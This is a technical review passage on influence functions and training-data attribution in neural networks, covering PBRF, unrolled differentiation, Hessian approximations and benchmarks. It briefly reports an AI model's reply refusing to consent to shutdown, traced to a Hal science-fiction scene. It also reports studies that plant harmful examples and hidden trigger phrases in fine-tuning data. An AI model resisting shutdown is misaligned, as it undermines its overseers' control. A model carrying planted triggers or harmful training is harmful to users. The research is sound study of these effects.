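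The table shows this last trade-off in the two-weight network when the target 1.5 is removed. Its middle column gives the exact solution of the penalised problem, without linear approximation.

| Damping λ | Retraining | Exact solution with the penalty | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Nearly all of the error is linearisation error when damping is weak. With strong damping, the influence estimate is close to the exact solution of the penalised problem, but that solution is far from the result of retraining.

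### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues gave a name to the last training problem in their chain before any linear approximation comes in. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the set of parameters that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ_s, xᵢ)) − (1/n)·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖².

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new prediction, minus the loss at the old one, minus the change in loss estimated from the slope at the old one. For the squared error ½(y − t)², it equals half the squared difference between the two predictions. The second term removes the example z by rewarding a higher loss on it, and the third keeps the parameters close to θ_s. In effect, the PBRF is the result of removing one example from a trained network while changing its other predictions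 and its parameters as little as possible.

If no example is removed, the solution is θ_s itself, whether or not training had converged. The curvature of the first and third terms at θ_s is exactly G + λI. The part of the Hessian that G leaves out is absent because D has zero slope at the old predictions. Repeating the derivation of the influence function for this new objective gives

θ − θ_s ≈ (1/n)·(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ_s).

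Researchers had adopted damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix G to get a usable inverse, but both also follow from the objective that defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). K-FAC and EK-FAC do not follow from it and remain approximations to G. The derivation also doesn't set the damping strength λ, and each value of λ defines a different PBRF.

The next table gives the correlations between influence estimates and three measured effects, for networks trained on 10% of the MNIST dataset. Each cell shows the Pearson correlation followed by the rank correlation. The MLP is a plain network with two hidden layers, and the other four networks are convolutional.

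| Network | PBRF | Retraining from θ_s | Retraining from the original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

Twenty removals are too few to give precise correlations. For the MLP, the rank correlation is 0.01, which suggests that a few extreme points produced the −0.55. Random examples also tend to have smaller effects than the highly influential ones that Basu and colleagues removed, so training noise probably lowers the correlations in the two retraining columns. The contrast with the PBRF column is still too large and too consistent to be an accident. LeNet is the weakest case in that column, as its influence estimates matched the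 large changes in loss but ordered the rest poorly.

### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto combined the damped Gauss–Newton formula with EK-FAC and applied it to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million. The team treated the attention layers as fixed and computed influence only through the other large layers of the transformer, which hold most of the parameters. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average measured curvature, so it adapts to the layer's scale, but the factor of a tenth doesn't come from the theory.

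With EK-FAC approximating the inverse Hessian, most of the remaining computation went into calculating a gradient for every training passage. "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" either calculated gradients only for 10,000 passages that shared words with the test text, or calculated them for millions of passages and used each gradient for many test texts at once.

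One test text was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. In the larger models, passages in one language also influenced text in another. But a training passage's influence fell almost to zero if it contained the relevant phrases in reverse order.

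Retraining such models to check these results would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF instead, using small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard iterative solver and orders of magnitude faster when there were many test inputs. Both correlated better with the PBRF than the plain gradient dot product did, so including the curvature matrix improved the estimates.

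None of this shows that deleting the Hal passage would have changed the model's reply. Each passage had only a small influence, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that many passages contributed to the replies. They set aside passages whose influence came from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They left open whether the method had scored these passages wrongly or the passages had really influenced the model in ways that made no sense to a human reader.

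### Does a new target make the theory unfalsifiable?

An obvious objection to the PBRF is that influence functions failed a test and their defenders replaced it with one the functions pass. If researchers can change what a formula is supposed to estimate whenever its estimates are wrong, no experiment can count against the formula.

The complaint is not decisive, because the PBRF has a definition besides "whatever the formula computes". Anyone can compute it by ordinary gradient descent on its objective, without using an influence function. The formula's estimate of the PBRF can therefore be wrong, as it was for LeNet's rankings and for the two-weight network with weak damping.

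A computable target also lets researchers compare estimators, which is hard with leave-one-out retraining because it is noisy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) used such a target to test estimates of the effect of removing whole groups of examples. The standard estimate adds up the members' influences. The paper divided each group into two clusters and reweighted each cluster's contribution to allow for the curvature that the standard estimate leaves out. It scored the predictions by R², which penalises errors in size as well as order. Multiplying the standard sum by a single fitted factor already improved the score on all three models tested. Using two clusters raised the median R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a classifier of dogs and fish with 30 percent of its data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent removed.

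Part of the complaint still holds, because a high correlation with the PBRF means little if someone chose λ to obtain it. λ appears in both the PBRF and the formula. Raising it brings the two closer for a reason unrelated to the training data, since a strong enough penalty keeps the parameters from moving far enough for the linear approximation to fail. In the two-weight network, raising λ from 0.001 to 1 cuts the formula's error against the PBRF from 0.27 to 0.07, but moves both further from the result of retraining.

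Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. They also argue that it is a better target than retraining when training stopped early, because retraining then mostly measures the effect of training for longer. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations inside a network, such as the formation of complex circuits, and they did not test how well it captures the training phenomena that interest them.

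The new claim, that the formula approximates the PBRF, is falsifiable and has mostly held up. Koh and Liang's claim that it approximates retraining failed on these networks, and redefining the target doesn't change that. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, and their evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that this quantity is useful to someone who wanted the effect of retraining.

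### Differentiating through training

Other researchers still aimed to predict the result of retraining, and looked for a derivation that fits how networks train. Schioppa and colleagues began with the local version of the formula, which needs an invertible Hessian but not convexity. They extended it to singular Hessians by holding the parameters fixed along the flat directions, but the extended formula doesn't predict where a new training run will end up.

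They therefore differentiated the training process, a technique that others call unrolled differentiation. Suppose that stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters θ_t at step t with learning rate η. Let r_t be the derivative of θ_t with respect to the amount by which an example loses weight. At the start r₀ = 0, and the chain rule then gives

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t)·r_t + η·g_t.

Here H_t is the Hessian on the current batch, and g_t is the example's share of the batch gradient, or zero if the example isn't in the batch. Each time the example appears, it adds a term to the derivative, and the curvature at each later step shrinks, stretches or rotates that term. The recursion works without a Hessian inverse, a unique minimum or convergence. An earlier method, TracIn, sums these terms but ignores how later steps change them.

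If the curvature in some direction is negative, the factor (1 − ηh) is greater than 1 and the push grows with every step. Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between the original run and the re-weighted one grows at most exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. They measured growth of this kind when fine-tuning BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews and when training a ResNet on CIFAR-10, keeping the order of the data and all random choices fixed.

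Schioppa and colleagues then tested how long influence estimates from one checkpoint stay useful as training continues. They down-weighted each of 32 training examples in turn and tracked the loss on 16 test examples, repeating the experiment nine times with new examples. For BERT, the estimates correlated strongly with the real changes after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then oscillated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was lower from the start and declined steadily. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning but should not be expected to predict the effect of full retraining.

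They used this to correct mistakes. For each misclassified input, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. On the film reviews, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2 percent on average.

Their conclusion about full retraining was too pessimistic. The recursion can cover a complete training run, but implementing it directly takes a lot of computation. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as steady within each. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by working backwards through training from the final output, reloading or recomputing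 the state at each step and adding up each example's contribution.

They removed random subsets of 1 percent of the training data, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes correctly, whereas the predictions from EK-FAC and from TRAK, a method based on a linearised network, were wrong by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20 percent, as expected of a linear approximation.

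These scores measure something slightly different from earlier ones. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so each retrained model differed from the original only in its training set. This removes the noise that normally limits the LDS. It also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because they estimate the average effect over many possible runs, which may differ from the effect on one particular run. This mismatch may explain part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25.

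MAGIC works only when training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weight of an example produces only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and adapting them can take some effort. Smooth training probably explains why MAGIC can succeed over a whole run although Schioppa and colleagues saw predictions fade after a few steps. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the later steps, but this ignores the influence of the data used in the early ones.

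The other limit is computation, since each test input takes three to five times as much as training the model once. For the CIFAR-10 network, that came to 15 minutes on one graphics processor, less than EK-FAC or TRAK needed for a single input. For thousands of test inputs, EK-FAC and TRAK are faster, because the time they take barely rises with the number of inputs.

### Predicting a distribution of models

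Fixing the random choices is one way to deal with noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The influence of an example is then the change in that distribution when the example is left out.

Comparing whole distributions of predictions reveals effects that an average hides. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, but removing a different one changed the distribution the most. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, retraining confirmed predictions that removing certain images would change the variance of a model's output but hardly change its mean. The ordinary LDS uses only means, so it would miss these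 images.

The same view explains much of the trouble with leave-one-out retraining, which they describe as "not broken, just noisy". When they compared distributions over many runs, common attribution methods matched the leave-one-out results well. A low correlation with leave-one-out results from single runs is therefore weak evidence against influence functions.

The warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues measured may be partly the same phenomenon, since it reflects how much the outcome depends on where training starts. Bae and colleagues responded by changing the quantity to be estimated, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues would keep the original quantity and train more models.

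Their framework also leads back to the classical formula without assuming convexity. Suppose that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that training settles into a local minimum, which may be degenerate. They proved that, under some further conditions, r_t then converges to

H⁺∇ℓ(z, θ*) + a part that lies in the flat directions.

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in directions that have curvature and ignores the others. The second part depends on the history of the run, and influence functions can't capture it. This doesn't matter for the output of the two-weight network, because to first order the output doesn't change in the flat direction. In a regression network trained on the concrete data, the flat part also had almost no effect on the quantities of interest. In that network, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation rose to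 about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates.

The theorem has conditions that large networks may not satisfy. Each curvature at the minimum must be either exactly zero or clearly above zero, but Schioppa and colleagues point to evidence that most cluster near zero. The gradient of the removed example must also have no component in the flat directions, or the derivative grows without limit. The result also describes training that runs for long enough, but developers often stop early on purpose.

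### What is left of the original derivation

The methods that followed Koh and Liang all estimate how a trained model responds to reweighting its training data, but they define that response differently.

| Effect being estimated | How it treats randomness in training | How to measure it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Classical leave-one-out effect | Assumes that every run reaches the same minimum | Train once more without the example |
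| PBRF | Starts from the finished network and keeps it close | Solve the modified training problem |
| Effect on one fixed run, as in MAGIC | Repeats the same starting weights and data order | Train again with the same random choices |
| Distributional effect | Includes the variation between runs | Train many models with and without the example |

Repaired influence functions still use a derivative with respect to the data weights. MAGIC shows that this derivative exists for deep networks when training is smooth, and that it predicts the effect of removing small random subsets of the data almost perfectly. Bayesian influence functions also estimate a derivative of this kind, using samples of parameters around the trained ones. The closed-form shortcut for calculating the derivative, which depends on a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian, failed.

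The shortcut kept the method's compute low because it needs only the finished parameters, one matrix inverse and one gradient per training example. MAGIC needs the states along the training run and, for each test input, several times the compute of training. That is feasible for a small image classifier or for fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter model, but not for the full training of a frontier model. At that scale the damped closed form is still the practical choice, and the evidence best supports treating its output as an estimate of the PBRF.

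## Whether influence functions beat methods that need no theory

Like the original formula, the repaired influence functions place an inverse curvature matrix between two gradients. If the theory explains their success, their predictions should improve as the matrix gets closer to the exact Hessian, and methods that leave out the matrix or don't use gradients at all should do worse.

Neither is guaranteed. In the two-weight network, a cruder matrix agreed with retraining better than a faithful one did, because two errors cancelled.

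### Does a more exact Hessian help?

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether that kind of luck is common. They trained small networks on Digits, a set of 1,797 images of handwritten numerals, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each half, or 5,000 networks in all. With 50 networks per half, training noise hardly lowers the LDS. Even at the noise level that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a perfect method would score 0.97.

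They then computed influence with five matrices, each adding one approximation to the one before: the exact Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, its layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. They used a pseudoinverse that ignored every direction whose curvature was 0.0001 or less in absolute value. They avoided damping because it would have changed the matrices by different amounts.

More faithful approximations to the Hessian generally gave better predictions, as measured by the LDS. The exact Hessian scored highest, with the Gauss–Newton matrix equal or slightly behind, followed by the layer blocks, EK-FAC and finally K-FAC.

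The table shows how much each approximation contributed to the change between the exact Hessian and K-FAC in an eight-layer network. Each column adds up to the total change, apart from rounding.

| Approximation added | Share of matrix error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
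| Layer blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% (a slight gain) | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused only 3.5 percent of the error in the matrix but 71.6 percent of the drop in LDS. The network still fitted its data badly, so the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix omits was still large. After 1,000 epochs, that part had almost vanished.

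This result fits poorly with the repaired theory. Bae and colleagues derived the Gauss–Newton matrix from the PBRF partly to deal with networks whose training had stopped early. Hong and colleagues instead compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, and the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix drops held useful information for predicting those results.

The shares don't show how large the total loss was. The five matrices had similar scores after 1,000 epochs, so the 47 percent there is a share of a small loss. The scores after 10 epochs were among the least precise. Hong and colleagues also attribute most of both the matrix error and the loss in attribution quality to K-FAC's curvature values. Their tables support this for the error in most settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never caused more than 46 percent of the LDS loss.

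The largest of these networks had only about 10,000 parameters, and all were fully connected. Hong and colleagues tested no curvature cutoff other than 0.0001, so it isn't clear how much the ordering depends on that value.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found a similar pattern in larger networks. EK-FAC gives a quick answer that more computation can't improve. The series that Koh and Liang used approaches the right answer, but converges slowly in directions of low curvature. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and runs the series, using EK-FAC to rescale each step so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar speeds. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. Its result approximates the inverse of the full damped Gauss–Newton matrix, without EK-FAC's simplifications.

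ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in most settings, which ranged from small regression problems to GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. It scored about 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the influence scores of several networks trained from different random starts often raised this to 0.6. The LDS improved most for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging. EK-FAC probably scored so low there because it makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers.

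Tuning probably doesn't explain these gains. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, and Wang and colleagues chose ASTRA's other settings by the same simple rules in all their experiments.

Removing the low-curvature directions from the calculation lowered the LDS substantially on MNIST and FashionMNIST. One reason is that the formula divides by the curvature and so gives these directions the most weight. Stopping the series early also suppresses them. Stopping after J steps of size α has nearly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ), so a thousand steps of size 0.01 add damping of about 0.1. The intended damping in this experiment was 0.0001. Some of the poor results reported for influence functions may therefore come from solvers that stopped too soon.

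### Rivals with less theory

Gradient similarity keeps the two gradients and drops the matrix. It comes from a method called TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues derived in 2020 by following training one step at a time. A step of gradient descent on example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. To first order, this changes the loss on a test example by

−η·∇ℓ(z_test, θ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z, θ).

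TracIn adds up these changes over all the steps that used z. Most tests on language models simplify it by computing the gradients only at the end of training. Many also divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. So gradient similarity still relies on some theory, but only on a first-order approximation of a single training step.

Representation similarity compares the network's activations on the training text with its activations on the test text, usually by cosine similarity, and uses no gradients. The result depends on what the network has learned, but no derivation connects it to the effect of removing a training example.

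BM25 is a keyword search formula from the 1990s. It adds up a score for each word that two texts share, and rare words count for more. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents for two models that behave differently.

### Finding examples of the same kind

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave an early, discouraging answer in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter language models, Llama2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless fine-tuning data. When the model gave a harmful reply, they checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first.

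With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, every method succeeded at least 92 percent of the time on Llama2. With about 230 harmless examples, representation similarity still succeeded 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the gradient dot product, 0.3 percent for Koh and Liang's stochastic series, and 7.3 percent for DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA. Representation similarity also did best at matching texts by emotion and at finding training examples containing the same hidden trigger phrase.

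Li and colleagues noticed that the influence functions behaved much like the plain dot product, and offered a theorem to explain it. According to the theorem, if the Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, then (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, which only rescales the dot product. But low rank is not enough, because the gradients may lie mainly in those few directions. In the two-weight network, the Hessian has rank one and both gradients lie entirely along its curved direction. With λ = 0.001, the damped inverse multiplies them by about 0.5, whereas I/λ would multiply them by 1,000. The theorem's error term, ‖H‖/λ², is small compared with 1/λ only if the damping is much larger than the curvature.

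They also argued that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24 to 90.95 percent, while fine-tuning on harmless ones barely changed it. The parameters moved the same distance, 0.13, in both cases, so distance is a poor guide to behaviour. But the influence formula also depends on the direction of the shift, not only its size.

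The experiments are harder to dismiss, but they used the plain dot product of gradients, so an example with a long gradient can score highly for almost any test text. Later work found that dividing by the gradient's length makes a large difference.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, includes both versions. One of its tasks hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. A second version of the task adds safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, in which an assistant refuses a toxic request. The table gives the scores for a Llama model with one billion parameters. A score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one.

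| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard, a trained safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Adding the EK-FAC matrix to the dot product helped a little, and dividing by length helped more. Adding the refusals made every method except the classifier much worse, because the other methods misclassified the refusals as unsafe examples. A classifier is the better choice for a developer who wants to filter out a known kind of dangerous text. Attribution is more useful when a model does something unexpected and nobody knows which kind of text to look for.

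The benchmark also tested whether these methods could choose good training data. They made little difference for a model with one billion parameters. At the later of two training stages, randomly chosen data gave an average accuracy of 49.83 percent on seven tests. Data chosen by BM25 and by gradient cosine both gave 50.26 percent, although gradient cosine took eleven times as much computation. A classifier that rates how educational a document is gave 50.63 percent.

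### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

In all these tasks, a training example counts as correct if it belongs to the right category, whereas influence functions estimate how an example changes the model's predictions. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) separated the question of whether a method finds text that states a fact from the question of whether it finds text that changes the model's prediction of that fact.

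"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" introduces TrackStar, which scores training passages in five steps to find those behind a model's answer. The paper tests it on a model with eight billion parameters, trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. The model was asked to complete statements such as "Carleton College is located in the following country".

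1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage, and divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated during training.
2. Compress the result to about 65,000 numbers by random projection.
3. Multiply it by the inverse square root of a curvature matrix, calculated from the products of many such gradients.
4. Scale it to length one.
5. Take the dot product with the test gradient, treated in the same way.

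The corrections in the first and third steps both approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix, so they have a basis in the influence formula. But the original formula uses only the curvature of the training loss, and Chang and colleagues also mixed gradients from the test questions into the curvature matrix, with a weight of 90 or 99 percent. This reduces the effect of whatever the questions have in common, such as their wording. They chose the weight to suppress roughly the 1,000 strongest shared components.

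To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose. They call this a tail-patch test. The table gives the results for 5,415 facts, first with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences to search and then with all of C4. "Found" is the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages. "Rise" is the average increase in the probability of the answer, in percentage points. Gecko is a text-embedding model trained for search, which compares texts by meaning as well as wording.

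| Method | Found, Wikipedia | Rise, Wikipedia | Found, C4 | Rise, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79% | 0.31 | 83% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 11% | 0.35 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 36% | 0.65 | 39% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 | 52% | 2.11 |

TrackStar was much better than BM25 and Gecko at finding text that changes the prediction, but much worse at finding text that states the fact. Even Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, less than the text TrackStar selected did.

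The passages that TrackStar found help explain this. For a question about a person's native language, its top result said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, it returned a biography of a different Alemayehu. Other results were plainly irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for a question about Cadillac.

The tail-patch test favours gradient methods over BM25 because, to first order, the effect of one more training step is the product of two gradients, which is what TracIn adds up. The test also measures the effect of seeing a passage again at the end of training, which could differ from the effect of training without the passage from the start.

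Comparing the gradient methods with each other is more informative. The plain dot product did worst, although by the first-order argument alone it should find the passages with the largest effect on the answer. Most of the improvement on C4 came from scaling the gradients to length one, which raised the score from 0.04 to 1.95. The mixed curvature matrix added another 0.16. That figure somewhat understates the contribution of curvature, because both gradient methods on C4 already included the optimiser's correction. On Wikipedia, where Chang and colleagues tested the parts separately, scaling to length one added 0.30 points to the plain dot product's score, and an ordinary curvature matrix then added 0.20.

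In theory, the scaling helps because it finds examples that change the test loss the most for a given change in the overall loss. The tail-patch test doesn't limit the change in overall loss, so this argument doesn't explain why the scaling helped there. Chang and colleagues concluded that the scaling must reduce noise.

BM25's advantage at finding facts also depends on how the test is built. A sentence stating that Carleton College is in the USA shares several words with the question. Jiao and colleagues disrupted this overlap by replacing names in the training text, for example Microsoft with Google, so that the text supported a false claim. BM25 then found 31 percent of the supporting examples for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Gradient cosine found 63 percent, but so did representation similarity, and the plain dot product found only 23 percent. On the smaller Pythia model,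 gradient cosine found 49 percent and EK-FAC 47 percent, ahead of representation similarity at 38 percent.

### Filtering a property out of the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues wanted firmer evidence about which data a model had learned from. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, starting from the same random weights. If only the first model could handle the property, the removed sentences must have helped it learn the property, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

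They trained GPT-2 models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English text from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed writing. For facts, they trained another model on Wikipedia. Each test item had a correct sentence and one or more incorrect ones that differed from it slightly. They kept only the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

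For each item, they scored about five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which removes much of what the two test sentences share. The table gives the results for the models trained on the most data. "Best precision" is the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods. Accuracies are percentages.

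| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Best precision | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are *few* / *all* cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86% | Lower |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | I'm *not playing* / *playing* anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which *girls ran* / *ran girls*? | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51% | About equal |
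| Reflexives | The boy hurt *himself* / *herself* | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in *France* / *Germany* | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26% | Lower |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent on the grammar items and almost zero on the facts.

The filtered models' accuracies show how far each result can be trusted. Filtering out existential "there" barely affected the model, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences, so the 86 percent is based on the small share of items that the filtered model got wrong. Filtering had even less effect on facts, leaving only 52 usable ones for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia, because the model could often guess the answer without the sentences that mentioned both names.

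The three influence methods were gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. All three used compressed gradients scaled to length one and differed only in the curvature matrix, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of what the matrix adds. Gradient similarity, which has no matrix, was consistently the weakest. K-FAC was best on all four kinds of grammar, and TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Of the three, K-FAC approximates the Hessian most closely, so its results on grammar support the theory.

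Greater fidelity did not always help. In a smaller comparison, EK-FAC averaged 56.1 percent precision on grammar and K-FAC 55.9 percent, although EK-FAC takes an extra pass through the data. EK-FAC's correction had clearly changed the LDS in experiments by Hong and colleagues. Precision among the top ten may be too coarse to show the difference, or the correction may matter less in these models. Changing the damping from 0.01 to 0.1 also had little effect, moving the averages by less than two points.

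The fine-tuning results in *Bergson* (2026), which describes the software that Sindlinger and colleagues used, also favour the more faithful matrix. The software's developers fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times. They approximately reproduced EK-FAC's published LDS and, as Sindlinger and colleagues report, EK-FAC agreed with retraining better than TrackStar did.

Many of the sentences counted as wrong were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text too much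 weight. Without the scaling, Chang and colleagues found that long, irrelevant passages ranked highest instead.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and used only GPT-2 designs. Their retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not which ones did. A method could correctly find the most influential sentences and still have low precision if those sentences lacked the property.

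### Why the rankings disagree

BM25's perfect score on reflexives and its poor score on facts have the same cause. BM25 adds up scores word by word, so subtracting the score for the incorrect sentence cancels every word that the two sentences share. For "himself" and "herself", this leaves a search for "himself", and nearly every sentence it finds has a reflexive. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it leaves a search for "France", and most sentences about France don't mention Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct version alone, BM25 did much better on facts.

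When many documents repeat a fact, each can state it without having much influence on the model's predictions. Suppose a thousand documents say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model, so each has a leave-one-out influence near zero, although a keyword search would correctly list them all. Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in C4, where fewer of TrackStar's results stated the fact when its two names appeared together in at least 10,000 passages. They attribute this partly to badly formed questions, and partly to the model learning common facts early, which leaves only small gradients at the end of training.

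The choice of method therefore depends on the question. BM25 is good for finding a source that supports a model's answer if the source uses similar words. Representation similarity is good for finding training examples of the same kind as a test input. Neither estimates how a prediction would change if the training data changed, and the best evidence that the curvature matrix helps comes from tests of such estimates.

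Those tests left out the strongest rivals. Hong and colleagues compared only versions of the influence formula, and Wang and colleagues added TracIn and TRAK but not BM25 or representation similarity. An LDS can be computed for either, since it needs only one score per training example. Jiao and colleagues came closer to such a comparison when they removed the examples that different methods had picked out for a fact and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen by attribution methods changed its factual predictions the most. But gradient cosine had found more supporting examples than EK-FAC on both models where they ran the two, so their results support using gradients more clearly than using the inverse Hessian.

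## The local learning coefficient and the guarantee behind its estimator

Singular learning theory deals with the degenerate minima that cause trouble for influence functions. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ (in this section λ no longer stands for damping). The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the value of λ at a particular solution.

### Half the parameter count

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how sharply the predictions change with the parameters, and it equals the Hessian of the loss at any parameters that exactly reproduce the distribution that generated the data. All other models are called singular. Watanabe (2012) explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that models with layers or hidden variables,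 including neural networks, are generally singular.

For regular models, Bayesian statistics gives a reason to count parameters. It starts from a prior φ(θ), which describes how plausible each θ is before any data arrive. Let L_n(θ) be the average loss on n training examples, where the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to an example. The free energy is

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(θ)) φ(θ) dθ,

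and a lower value means that the model, averaged over its prior, explains the data better.

Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n add almost nothing to this integral. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n × minimum loss) times the volume of the parameters within 1/n of the minimum. In a regular model the loss near its minimum is a bowl, so this region has a width of order 1/√n in each of the d directions and a volume of order n^(−d/2). Taking the negative logarithm gives

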